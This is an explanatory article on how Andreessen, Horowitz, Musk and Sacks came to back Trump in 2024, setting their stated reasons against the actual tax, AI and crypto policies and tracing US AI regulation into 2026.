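# How the "tech right" formed in 2024: Andreessen, Horowitz, Musk and Sacks back Trump

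## What "tech right" means and where Silicon Valley stood before 2024

"Tech right" is a loose name for the technology investors, founders and executives who moved to the political right in the early 2020s, most visibly by backing Donald Trump for president in 2024. Its best-known members that year were Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Elon Musk and David Sacks, who all endorsed Trump in June and July. Their industry had favored Democrats for decades, so the endorsements started a debate about what had changed.

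Andreessen, Horowitz and Sacks are venture capitalists, who raise money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families and invest it in young companies. Most of those companies fail, and the profit comes from the few that go public or are bought by bigger firms. Much of the tech money behind Trump went to super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

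### The four men before 2024

Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and later founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, with Horowitz. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* lists the Democrats he supported for president: Bill Clinton in 1996, Al Gore in 2000, John Kerry in 2004, Barack Obama in 2008 and Hillary Clinton in 2016. Andreessen and Sacks both backed the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012, as Ben Tarnoff noted in The New York Review of Books in September 2024, so the Free Press introduction is not quite right to describe Andreessen's politics as always Democratic. Horowitz has praised Obama for always wanting to hear what business had to say.

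Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and in 2022 he bought Twitter, which he renamed X. He had supported Obama and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard's views on trade*, preferred Hillary Clinton in 2016. In May 2022 he wrote on Twitter that he had voted Democratic in the past and would now vote Republican. Tarnoff counts among the causes a slight in August 2021, when the Biden White House held a summit for electric vehicle makers and left Musk out, reportedly because of Tesla's hostility to unions.

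Sacks has the most mixed political record of the four. He was chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal, sold his workplace-messaging company Yammer to Microsoft for $1.2 billion in 2012, and founded the venture firm Craft in 2017. Since 2020 he has co-hosted *All-In*, a weekly podcast on technology and politics. According to Bloomberg Businessweek (2024), he gave $50,000 to Romney in 2012 and $33,400 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, which he now says was a favor to a friend. His wife gave $50,000 to Trump that year. Sacks sat out the 2020 race, and after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 he said that Trump had disqualified himself from national office. He then gave almost $2 million to national candidates, most of it to J.D. Vance, the investor who became a senator from Ohio. In the 2024 race he first backed Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, and Robert F.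 Kennedy Jr.

### Where the label came from

RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) says that Richard Hanania, a right-wing political writer, "seems" to have coined the term "tech right" in a 2023 Substack post, the year before the endorsements of Trump. In his 2026 essay *Why the Tech Right Failed*, Hanania claims only to be the first writer to popularize the term.

In *Understanding the Tech Right*, Hanania proposed the term "tech right" to replace TESCREAL, an acronym that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the academic Émile Torres use for a cluster of futurist ideas common in Silicon Valley. He thought these critics had spotted something real but given it a horrible name. He chose the new name because many of the movement's leading figures work in tech and because their views on technology are basic to how they see everything else.

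Hanania defines the tech right as combining the right's acceptance of inequality with the left's openness to change, and he derives most of its other positions from that pairing. He reasons that people who accept unequal outcomes and welcome disruption will like free markets, and also Bitcoin, as money outside state control. People who think talent is largely inherited, as Hanania does, will oppose affirmative action and corporate diversity programs. He distinguishes the group from libertarians because it supports tough policing and public spending on science. He also refuses to call it conservative, since Musk favored legal immigration and the biotech projects the group supports, such as gene editing, have their firmest opponents on the religious right.

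The political writer John Ganz, who called Hanania an open racist, read the post the same year and recognized much the same combination, though he did not welcome it as Hanania did. His Unpopular Front essay *Blood and the Machine* calls it "reactionary modernism", the historian Jeffrey Herf's term for German thinkers of the 1920s and 1930s who wanted advanced technology without liberal democracy.

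Hanania's examples of the tech right included Musk, Andreessen and Sacks, along with the investors Peter Thiel and Joe Lonsdale, but not Horowitz. He associated the group with DeSantis rather than Trump. Musk, Sacks and Lonsdale all supported DeSantis, and Hanania thought they had simply picked the most plausible "anti-woke" Republican who wasn't Trump.

By July 2024 the phrase had a narrower use, as a name for the people declaring for Trump. The economics writer Noah Smith used it that way in *Understanding the new Tech Right* on July 17, the day after Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support. But the press had not settled on the term. The same day, Mary Harrington called the group the "Progressive Right" in UnHerd (2024), and City Journal's *Tech for Trump* used "tech bros for Trump". DOGE, Musk's 2025 drive to cut the federal government, probably made "tech right" common. Afterward,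 Smith (2025) wrote in *The Tech Right is not succeeding* that the whole country knew about the tech right.

The term became vaguer as more people used it. After the election, the technology writer Jasmine Sun complained in the newsletter jasmi.news that left-wing commentators were applying it to almost any founder who spoke up about policy. Sun suspected that many of the founders then defending visas for skilled immigrants had voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. Sun treats the tech right as one faction in a "progress coalition" that also includes liberals who want faster building and more research.

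### A Democratic industry with a few exceptions

RealClearBooks puts the Democratic share of Silicon Valley's political donations since 2000 at 70 to 80 percent, while The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* puts the tech industry's share in 2020 at 98 percent. The gap may come partly from the year, since Trump was on the ballot in 2020, and partly from whose money each count includes. Hanania observed in 2023 that tech employees gave overwhelmingly to Democrats, while chief executives and corporate political committees split more evenly. If that is right, an industry-wide percentage describes employees' donations better than those of owners such as Andreessen, Horowitz, Musk and Sacks.

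Tech's leaders also gave politicians little money for people so rich, so a few large checks could stand out. City Journal reports that even senior figures in the Valley gave less than mid-tier energy executives did, and that Y Combinator, the best-known program for launching startups, hired its first head of public policy only in the year before the endorsements.

Voting followed a similar pattern to donations. In 2020 Joe Biden won more than 72 percent of the vote in Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley. But Tarnoff points out that the county voted Republican in every presidential election from 1972 to 1984, when men who had grown rich on Cold War electronics ran the industry. It switched in 1988, narrowly backing Michael Dukakis. Tarnoff explains the change partly by policy and partly by flattery, as Democrats in the Clinton and Obama years told tech founders that their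 success would benefit everyone.

Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal with Musk, was Trump's most prominent backer in tech in 2016 and one of very few. Others included Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, but people in tech who supported Trump risked being shunned. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said in 2016 that he would "absolutely" throw someone off his board for donating to Trump. In 2024 he co-hosted a Trump fundraiser with Sacks, his fellow *All-In* host. Thiel's own support had cooled by then. He told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that Trump's administration had been crazier and more dangerous than he expected, and as of September 2024 he had given nothing to that year's campaign.

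### Why some investors moved

Liberals most often explain the tech right by saying that Democrats pushed its members away. Sun, Smith and the journalist Kelsey Piper have each argued a version of this, saying that the party turned away from markets under Biden and made an opponent of an industry that was socially liberal but wanted to be left alone. In a reply to readers of jasmi.news, Sun restates Piper's complaint about antitrust, which is that lowering barriers for small companies does more for competition than punishing the largest ones.

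Smith's account is the most detailed, and its best evidence is timing. He argues that technology companies could ignore taxes and regulation while money was cheap, but that the bust of 2022 made both matter. Tarnoff's figures fit this argument. US venture funds raised a record $173 billion in 2022, then 60 percent less in 2023. The administration's policies on crypto, AI, antitrust and taxes reached investors just as their business got harder. But four of the seven pressures Smith lists are cultural: hostile press coverage of tech, diversity programs and employee activism, the memory of online shaming campaigns, and the unease of some Jewish and Asian Americans with progressive politics. He also thought the press was exaggerating the shift.

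In *Enshittification and the Bitterness of Billionaire Bros*, the economist Paul Krugman doubts that Biden's regulations themselves explain much. He argues that they were weaker than Europe's and would not have cut profits significantly, though the industry was right to expect more of them. An essay in The New Republic goes further and faults Biden for trying, in vain, to placate tech's chief executives. These objections weaken the claim that Biden's policies did serious damage. They do less to weaken the claim that investors feared what would come next, and that fear may have been enough to explain their shift to the right.

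Jordan McGillis (2026), in *How liberals lost tech*, thinks that the liberal account begins too late. He argues that populism itself attracted some technologists, rather than being something they accepted in exchange for deregulation. His central case is Thiel, who sees universities, the Democratic Party and much of tech itself as defenders of a stale status quo. In January 2020, a year before Biden took office, Thiel wrote in an email about a "broken generational compact" that left younger Americans shut out of what their elders had enjoyed. McGillis concedes that the explanation that starts with Biden seems to fit Andreessen and Horowitz, two of the men whom people most want to explain.

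Andreessen's account of himself supports both sides. After Trump won in 2024, he told The Free Press that Trump's rise had left him confused from 2015 to 2020 and that rebuilding his view of politics took six years, much of it spent reading. The Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* quotes him as saying that by 2013 the typical new arrival from Harvard believed that capitalism and tech were evil. He also said that the Biden administration proved "far more radical" than he had expected. His account is slightly at odds with his endorsement of Hillary Clinton in 2016. Sacks is a better example of an early break. In 1995 he and Thiel published *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on campus multiculturalism, though in 2016 he said that the book no longer represented him.

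Andreessen's complaint about young recruits also fits the argument of media scholar Nathan Schneider. In *Tech's Turn to Trump was a Labor Story*, Schneider argues that tech's owners turned right for the reason business elites usually do, to gain more power over their workers. During Trump's first term, engineers were scarce and well paid, which gave them a lot of leverage. They walked out over sexism and refused to build tools for the military and for immigration enforcement. Smith notes that employee protests in 2018 led Google to drop some defense contracts. The owners then pushed back by closing the open staff meetings and chat channels where dissent had spread. After buying Twitter, Musk fired the teams that moderated content and ordered the remaining staff back to the office. Layoffs across the industry followed.

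This account has an advantage over the others because Ganz made the argument well in advance. In April 2022, when Musk was still trying to buy Twitter, he wrote that tech's owners wanted to break the power of employees they considered "woke", an outlook he called "bossism". In Unpopular Front's *Big Tech's Class War Politics*, written after the election, he argues that their attack extends to the whole class of educated professionals, but notes that only a fraction of Silicon Valley had defected.

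One weakness of the labor account is that owners could discipline their staff without help from Washington, and by 2023 they were doing so under a Democratic president. The fall in tech valuations after the pandemic is also a simpler explanation for the layoffs. Smith argues that a company doesn't need a Republican in the White House to dismiss its diversity team. But he accepts that the labor account may be partly right, because the Biden administration firmly supported diversity programs, and an executive who cut them might fear the consequences if Democrats stayed in power.

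## The endorsements of June and July 2024

Sacks, Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz all endorsed Trump between June 6 and July 16, 2024, when Joe Biden was still his opponent. They came to support him in different ways, and the reasons they gave overlap less than the label "tech right" suggests.

### Sacks's fundraiser

Sacks endorsed Trump before the other three did, though Trump was far from his first choice. After writing Trump off in January 2021, he helped launch DeSantis's campaign and co-hosted fundraisers for Kennedy and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy. He also gave money to a few Democrats, including Senator Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, days after she refused to weaken the filibuster. By June 2024, as Bloomberg Businessweek observed, Trump was the only candidate left with a serious chance of beating Biden. Sacks told the magazine that he did not want Biden to win again and had been "looking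 at all the alternatives".

Sacks and Palihapitiya hosted the fundraiser on June 6 at Sacks's house in Pacific Heights, San Francisco, at $300,000 a head. A week earlier, a New York jury had convicted Trump of 34 felonies. Within hours of the verdict, Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, posted that he would give Trump $300,000. Sacks replied that Trump had many supporters in Silicon Valley who were afraid to admit it, and that each "act of courage" made it easier for others to come forward.

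The event sold out and reportedly raised $12 million (Fortune, 2024). Crypto executives were among the guests. One, Ryan Selkis of the research company Messari, told Alex Heath of The Verge that he had worried about his safety on the way in. He had expected angry protesters but found a crowd that he estimated favored Trump ten to one.

Sacks was already a major backer of Vance. Just before the fundraiser, a Republican consultant told Bloomberg that Sacks's influence might grow along with Vance's. In July, Trump chose Vance as his running mate.

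On the day of the fundraiser, Sacks also posted an essay endorsing Trump. It has four headings: the economy, Ukraine, the border and "lawfare", a term for prosecution used as a political weapon. AI and crypto have no heading, but he brought up both on Fox News the next evening, as Lopez (2024) reported in *Top Silicon Valley investor predicts 'cascade' of Trump support*. Sacks said Biden's administration had been "extremely hostile toward the crypto industry" and was already trying to overregulate AI. He also said the support was "not that transactional".

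The two lists differ partly because Sacks was answering different questions. In the essay he gave his own reasons, while the Fox host, Laura Ingraham, had asked him what Trump's backers in Silicon Valley hoped to gain. On that reading, he thought crypto and AI would win over his peers, but he himself was moved by Ukraine and the prosecutions. However, a venture capitalist has an obvious reason to keep business interests out of a public endorsement, so the essay can't establish what mattered most to him. In June he told Bloomberg that the life of a political appointee looked like "a lot of glad-handing". After the election, Trump made Sacks his adviser on AI and crypto.

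### Musk's money and his endorsement

In March 2024 Musk told the journalist Don Lemon that he was "leaning away" from Biden but did not want to "put a thumb on the scale monetarily". He said he might endorse someone in the final stretch, and would explain exactly why if he did. Hendrix (2024), in *Elon Musk Endorses Donald Trump Following Assassination Attempt at Campaign Rally*, cites both these remarks and a June post in which Musk promised that X would stay neutral while he voiced his own opinions. By then Musk and Trump were talking regularly. Musk was advising Trump on electric vehicles and crypto, and he told Tesla's shareholders that month that Trump would call him "out of the blue for no reason".

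On July 12 Bloomberg reported that Musk had already given money to America PAC, a super PAC paying for door-to-door canvassing for Trump. *In a striking reversal, Tesla CEO Elon Musk donates to Trump's reelection* (Jacobs and Allison, 2024) relied on anonymous sources, who described the sum as sizable but gave no figure.

The next evening a gunman opened fire at Trump's rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, wounding him in the ear and killing a spectator. Within about an hour Musk posted a clip on X of Trump with his fist raised and wrote, "I fully endorse President Trump and hope for his rapid recovery." *Elon Musk endorses Trump after shooting at campaign rally* (Ma, 2024) also quotes a later post in which Musk said that the last candidate this tough in America was Theodore Roosevelt. Neither post contained the explanation he had promised Lemon.

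Musk gave his reasons piecemeal over the following months. He praised Trump's "courage under fire" in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman and added that an endorsement did not mean agreeing with everything a person had ever done, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk says his endorsement of Trump doesn't mean he agrees with*. On August 12 he interviewed Trump on X and told him that Trump's conduct during the shooting had played a part in the decision, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

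The rest of that conversation was more about policy. Whitworth (2024), in *What's going on inside Elon Musk's head?*, reports that Musk called Trump "the path to prosperity" and Kamala Harris, by then the Democratic candidate, the opposite. Musk also volunteered to serve on a commission to cut government waste. Trump replied, "You're the greatest cutter," according to ABC News' *Trump and Musk talk about assassination attempt and deportations during glitchy chat*. The Washington Times (2024) thought Trump's stance on illegal immigration had done the most to draw Musk toward him in recent years.

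If the Bloomberg report is right, the shooting cannot be why Musk took Trump's side, because he had already given money to help elect him. Musk has since said much the same. In a February 2025 interview alongside Trump, he told the Fox News host Sean Hannity that the shooting was "a precipitating event" that sped up something he was going to do anyway. Trump replied that he hadn't known that, according to Fox News (2025). Musk was sitting next to the president he worked for and had reasons to describe his loyalty as long-standing, so the interview proves little by itself. The July 12 report is much better evidence because it was published before the shooting and could not have been shaped to fit it.

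The shooting may still have affected the timing and force of Musk's endorsement. In March he had said he might endorse a candidate late in the race, but he endorsed Trump in mid-July.

### Sacks at the Republican convention

Two days after the shooting, Sacks spoke on the opening night of the Republican National Convention in Milwaukee. The evening's theme was the economy, and the featured speaker was Teamsters president Sean O'Brien. In his speech, which PBS News' *2024 Republican National Convention* (2024) carried, O'Brien complained that workers were being sold out to big banks and big tech. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was an odd fit for that program, and he did not use his six and a half minutes to speak for his industry.

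Sacks began with San Francisco, saying Democratic rule had turned its streets into "a cesspool of open encampments and open drug use" (quoted in Hot Air, 2024, a conservative blog). But his main argument was that Biden had brought the world to the brink of a third world war. He said Biden had "provoked, yes, provoked, the Russians to invade Ukraine" by talking about expanding NATO. He called Biden's policy on the war between Israel and Hamas incoherent, and joked that the country needed a president who could handle a crisis after Biden's bedtime.

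Sacks's speech went over badly in the hall. Mediaite's *Pro-Trump Entrepreneur David Sacks Brutally Roasted for 'Bombing' in RNC Speech* (2024) describes several pauses for applause that never came and a crowd that responded most when he named Trump and Vance. Most of the posts that Mediaite collected came from people who disliked his remarks about Ukraine. One poster reported booing, while the others reported silence. Hot Air's writer, however, counted him among the night's good speakers and was impressed to learn that he was a self-made immigrant.

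National Review, a conservative magazine that supports Ukraine, objected to the argument itself. It recalled that Jeane Kirkpatrick, Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, had told the 1984 convention that Democrats always blamed America for what the Kremlin did. The magazine argued that Republicans were now doing the same. The next day, Sacks posted that it had been a rough time for "neocons and Ukraine stans", first with Vance's selection and then with his own speech.

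Sacks had criticized Biden's Ukraine policy well before he backed Trump. In March 2024 he gave a talk of more than 40 minutes called "Biden's Backfire" at a gala for American Moment, a right-leaning Washington group that he helps fund. UnHerd (2024) reported that he called NATO's open door to Ukraine "unbelievably reckless" and blamed Biden for wrecking a possible peace agreement in Istanbul in 2022. Ukraine also has its own heading in his June essay. He had a clearer record on Ukraine, which has nothing to do with the tech industry, than on any of his other stated reasons for supporting Trump.

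### Andreessen and Horowitz

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), by contrast, promised to judge politicians only by how they treated startups, the part of the tech industry the two invest in. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on July 5, they announced that their firm would support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who hurt them, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues", and would work in good faith with anyone in between. "Little Tech" was their name for startups, as opposed to the big established companies.

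Andreessen and Horowitz argue that American power depends on leadership in technology, and therefore on the startups that produce it. They say large companies lobby for rules that they can afford to follow and newcomers can't, which economists call regulatory capture. Andreessen and Horowitz blame it for slow productivity growth and for the high prices of housing, education and health care. Slow growth, in their view, then makes politics nastier, because one group can gain only at another's expense.

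They went on to list six complaints about the federal government:

- Regulators were using investigations and threats against blockchain companies.
- The same treatment was on its way for AI.
- Agencies were pressing banks to cut off startups and founders they disfavored.
- Agencies were blocking big companies from buying startups.
- Defense and intelligence buyers favored large contractors.
- The administration had proposed a tax on unrealized capital gains, meaning the rise in value of an asset that its owner has not yet sold.

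They partly blamed startups themselves for not showing up in Washington as big companies do. Their requests included more nuclear power and more visas for skilled immigrants.

Around the same time, Andreessen and Horowitz had a three-hour dinner with Trump at Bedminster, his golf club in New Jersey. On their podcast of July 16, Andreessen said the dinner was ten days earlier. They also discuss the shooting of July 13 in that episode, so they must have recorded it between July 13 and July 16, which puts the dinner between about July 3 and July 6. Within days of that dinner, they published their promise to judge every politician by one standard.

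In *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the candidates' policies toward startups and then said they would support Trump. Their main reasons were taxes, AI and crypto, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). On AI, they read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's executive order of October 2023, which among other things required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Andreessen said they had "confirmed all this" with Trump over dinner. Horowitz liked the simplicity of Trump's view that AI was frightening but it would be worse if China won.

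Horowitz said "Sorry, Mom" on the podcast, adding that she was going to be angry with him for backing Trump. The blog post *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* quotes the apology and calls it selfish to put crypto rules and a tax on unrealized gains ahead of concerns about mass deportations and threats to contraception. Andreessen and Horowitz had already answered that objection on July 5 by promising to ignore everything except startup policy, but they did not argue that voters should choose a president that way.

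On July 17, Sacks posted a list of 17 names, including Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz, with the invitation "Come on in, the water's warm." Fortune (2024) reproduced the post.

### Access and policy

Much of the podcast was about who would meet them. Horowitz said that they had tried and failed to see Biden. They had also asked at least half a dozen times to meet Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was bringing cases against crypto companies. Horowitz had tried to reach him through a former office mate of Gensler's at MIT, also without success. He found this hard to understand because he considered a16z the largest crypto investor in the world. But he spoke of the Trumps as family friends. Trump's daughter Ivanka had just been to his house with her children, and they had all gone to see the magician David Copperfield.

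In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that these passages reveal the two investors' true motive. He says their real complaint "was never about policy" and that they wanted a president who would let them help write the rules. Part of his evidence is how they responded in June 2026, when the Trump administration made the AI company Anthropic turn off its newest models and had OpenAI limit the release of another. Masnick considers this far more heavy-handed than anything Biden had suggested, yet he could find no public sign that either man regretted his choice.

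He also quotes Jason Calacanis, who hosts *All-In* with Sacks. When Tim Miller of The Bulwark asked Calacanis why investors were so upset with a president who never raised their taxes, he said, "Because Biden didn't return their calls."

Biden's senior officials did meet them, which counts against this theory. In the same passage of the podcast, Horowitz says they had seen Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. If access was all they wanted, those meetings should have softened them, but by Andreessen's account some of their meetings with officials had the opposite effect. Fortune (2024) reported that in November 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan about "the most alarming meetings" that spring, in which officials laid out plans for full government control of AI and told him not to bother with startups.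 When Rogan asked what one does after a meeting like that, Andreessen answered, "You endorse Donald Trump," as quoted in Power Line's *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It's True* (2024).

Andreessen told Rogan this after Trump had won, when a dramatic version suited him, and the officials he described might remember the meetings differently. But the grievance predated the election. On the July podcast, Horowitz complained that the White House inner circle believed startups would not matter in AI and that only a few companies would be able to build large models.

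Calacanis's fuller answer also supports Masnick's argument less than the short one does. He said that people in business want to get into the room so they can explain which regulation makes no sense and have it changed, which makes access a means of changing policy. He added that he was describing how others think, not his own view. And when the official who refuses to meet investors is also suing companies they have invested in, it is hard to separate their complaint about access from their complaint about policy.

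So Masnick goes too far in saying that policy never mattered. It is harder to answer the weaker charge that the two men believed Trump because he made time for them. On AI, they were relying on a passage in a party platform and what Trump told them over dinner. As Techdirt points out, Trump has a long history of telling people what they want to hear. Yet they gave Trump, who had flattered them, far more benefit of the doubt than they gave the Biden administration, whose senior officials had met with them and disagreed.

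### How the reasons compare

Only Andreessen and Horowitz based their case for Trump on technology policy. Sacks said his industry cared about crypto and AI, but neither appeared in the headings of his endorsement. When Musk eventually explained his endorsement, he talked mostly about prosperity, government waste and Trump's courage. He had, however, been advising Trump on crypto and electric vehicles, and Trump's policy on electric vehicles stood to affect Tesla.

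The four men asked for different things on immigration. Sacks gave the border its own heading and Musk wanted a crackdown on illegal crossings, while Andreessen and Horowitz asked for more skilled immigrants and said they would otherwise stay out of the issue. The two positions are compatible, but they appeal to different parts of Trump's coalition. Sacks also centered his convention speech on Ukraine, which the Little Tech Agenda does not mention.

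The shooting affected Andreessen as well as Musk. Andreessen said on the podcast that it "really hits hard" when you know the man and his family. But he had been to Bedminster about a week before Butler, Musk had already given his money, and Sacks had endorsed Trump more than a month earlier. The shooting made it easier to support Trump publicly, particularly where people had feared being shunned for it, but it does little to explain why any of them preferred him to Biden.

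## The four policy complaints and what the policies said

Andreessen and Horowitz complained about four policies. Three of them, on taxes, AI and crypto, were the main subjects of their podcast. The fourth, on antitrust, got a single line in the Little Tech Agenda. All four complaints concern published proposals, orders or lawsuits, so they are easier to check than the two men's accounts of private meetings.

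### Taxes

Andreessen called Biden's proposed tax on unrealized capital gains "the final straw". He argued that a founder's wealth is mostly shares in a private company, which are hard to sell. When new investors pay a higher price, the founder becomes richer on paper without receiving any cash. A 25 percent tax on the increase would force founders to keep selling shares in their companies. He said nobody would start a company on those terms when Google pays in cash, and that "venture capital just ends".

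The U.S. Treasury Department's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals*, published in March 2024, proposed a 25 percent minimum tax on total income, including unrealized gains, for people with more than $100 million in net wealth. Treasury argued that gains go untaxed until the asset is sold and may never be subject to income tax if the owner dies first. NSTP's *Treasury Releases Fiscal 2025 Greenbook* says the tax would apply to the wealthiest 0.01 percent of taxpayers and raise $502.7 billion over ten years.

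Several of the details matter for founders:

- **Phase-in.** The tax could not exceed half of a person's wealth above $100 million, so the full 25 percent applied only from $200 million.
- **Installments.** Taxpayers could spread the first year's bill over nine years and each later bill over five.
- **Illiquid wealth.** People with less than 20 percent of their wealth in tradeable assets, such as listed shares, could leave their other assets out of the calculation. They would pay an extra charge when they eventually sold, of up to 10 percent of the gain.

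A founder whose only wealth is $150 million in private shares that cost nothing to acquire would owe a quarter of that, $37.5 million, without the phase-in. The phase-in caps the bill at half of $50 million, or $25 million. Over nine years, that comes to about $2.8 million a year, just under 2 percent of the holding.

A founder on a modest salary could not pay that without borrowing or selling shares, and the bill would grow with the company. If a funding round doubled the shares' value to $300 million the next year, the founder would owe another $50 million, and that year's payments would total about $12.8 million. So under the general rule, founders could have been forced to sell shares, as Andreessen said.

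However, the kind of founder Andreessen described, with no tradeable assets, could have avoided the general rule by choosing the illiquid treatment. The founder would then have owed nothing until selling the shares, in exchange for an extra charge of up to $15 million. The tax would therefore not have forced such a founder to sell.

The complaint is stronger for someone with $110 million in a startup and $40 million in listed shares, who would be over the 20 percent limit, though that person could sell the listed shares first. A founder whose company went public would also lose the exemption and might have to give up some control of the company to pay the tax, but by then the shares would be easy to sell.

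Fortune's description of the proposal as a tax of "25% annually" was also not quite right. Payments would have counted toward the tax due on a later sale, and Treasury would have refunded some of the money if the shares lost enough value.

Andreessen and Horowitz could have made a better argument by focusing on the tax due on a sale. The same document proposed raising the top rate on long-term capital gains from 23.8 to 44.6 percent. Together with the maximum charge for illiquid assets, the higher rate could have cost the founder about $82 million of the $150 million. Supporters of Biden's plan thought the higher rate was fair. Wamhoff (2024), in *Revenue-Raising Proposals in President Biden's Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Plan*, describes the aim as making the wealthiest pay tax on capital gains as they do on other income. People can reasonably disagree about whether founders deserve a lower rate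 than well-paid employees, but that question has little to do with forced sales.

Andreessen also predicted that the threshold would fall and the rate would rise over time. That was a guess about future Congresses, and the Congress in office in 2024 was not going to pass even the initial proposal. The law firm Proskauer's *Summary of the Biden Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Green Book Tax Proposals* (2024) notes that the document was not proposed legislation and mostly repeated earlier ideas. With Republicans in control of the House, a JD Supra article (2024) predicted that most of the proposals would "go nowhere this year" but called them "harbingers of the future". Congress never enacted the minimum tax, and Trump ran on making his own tax cuts permanent.

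### AI

Andreessen warned that Biden's executive order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI", meaning a cartel of a few large companies. He called the government's treatment of crypto "the foreshadowing of what's gonna happen in AI", according to DL News' *A16z founders tout Trump's crypto cred in endorsement*.

The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, protections against theft and safety test results. The department also had to require anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power.

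Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the rules covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Few if any models had been trained with that many operations when Biden signed the order.

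These reports were compulsory, so TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) is wrong to call the order a series of voluntary commitments. But the reporting rules did not require a license to train a model or permission to release one, and they did not limit who could own a large cluster.

The thresholds put the burden on the largest developers and spared nearly all startups, so it is hard to see a cartel in them. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists stifled competition among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could cause. Biden's later AI order, in the Federal Register (2025), describes a market open to small developers as a priority of the 2023 order. Such statements are easy for an administration to make, but they are some evidence against a plan for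 a cartel.

Andreessen's fear makes more sense as a prediction. Commerce could change the thresholds, and even if it didn't, more startups would cross them as computing became cheaper. Biden's AI adviser Ben Buchanan later told Ezra Klein, in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something its successors would have to address. If so, investors were right to expect more rules, but not necessarily ones that favored a few companies.

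The evidence for the cartel comes from Andreessen's account of his meetings with officials that spring, and TechCrunch noted that the public did not know whom he had met. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said of Andreessen's account, "I don't think it's true," according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman had been in meetings with officials and other AI companies and said nobody had proposed anything like it. OpenAI would have been an obvious member of such a cartel, so Altman had a reason to deny it. But he also called the administration "not that effective", which suggests he wasn't trying to protect it.

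The two investors have given different versions of their most alarming story, about banning mathematics. On the July 2024 podcast, Andreessen claimed to be quoting an official "verbatim" as saying that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and "will classify any area of math" that it thought was leading in a bad direction.

Horowitz gave a different account in a February 2026 interview, *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). He recalled bringing up the subject himself by arguing that restricting AI models amounted to outlawing math. He said the official answered, "Yes, we can do that," and mentioned nuclear physics in the 1940s.

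Both versions include the comparison with nuclear physics, so an official probably did make it. But Horowitz describes a reply about what the government *could* do, while Andreessen describes a threat. Horowitz's version is somewhat more believable because it is less dramatic and includes his own part in the exchange, though he was recalling it almost two years later. Even in his version, it was a careless answer to give someone worried about government control. The reporting rules do not make any mathematics secret.

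In its platform of July 8, 2024, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal the order and support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

The hands-off policy lasted until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House. Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), apparently a repost of a Politico report, describes a plan under which AI companies might have to go through the government before releasing new models. One senior official played down the plan, saying only "one or two people" in the White House were keen on regulation.

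The plan under discussion allowed 90 days for review. Trump weakened it after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was an eternity in AI, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). The order Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

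That clause did not stop the government from using other powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives June's forced suspension of an Anthropic model as an example. In late June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let some companies and agencies use Mythos again, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*. By July 1 the government had lifted its export controls on Mythos and a second model, Fable, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*. OpenAI made "many changes" while talking to officials before a release, Altman told Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*

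The White House finished its framework for voluntary reviews that summer but did not plan to publish it. Officials walked selected companies through it, while uninvited companies remained "in the dark", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). By September OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model was undergoing a voluntary review, which Altman called "productive" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

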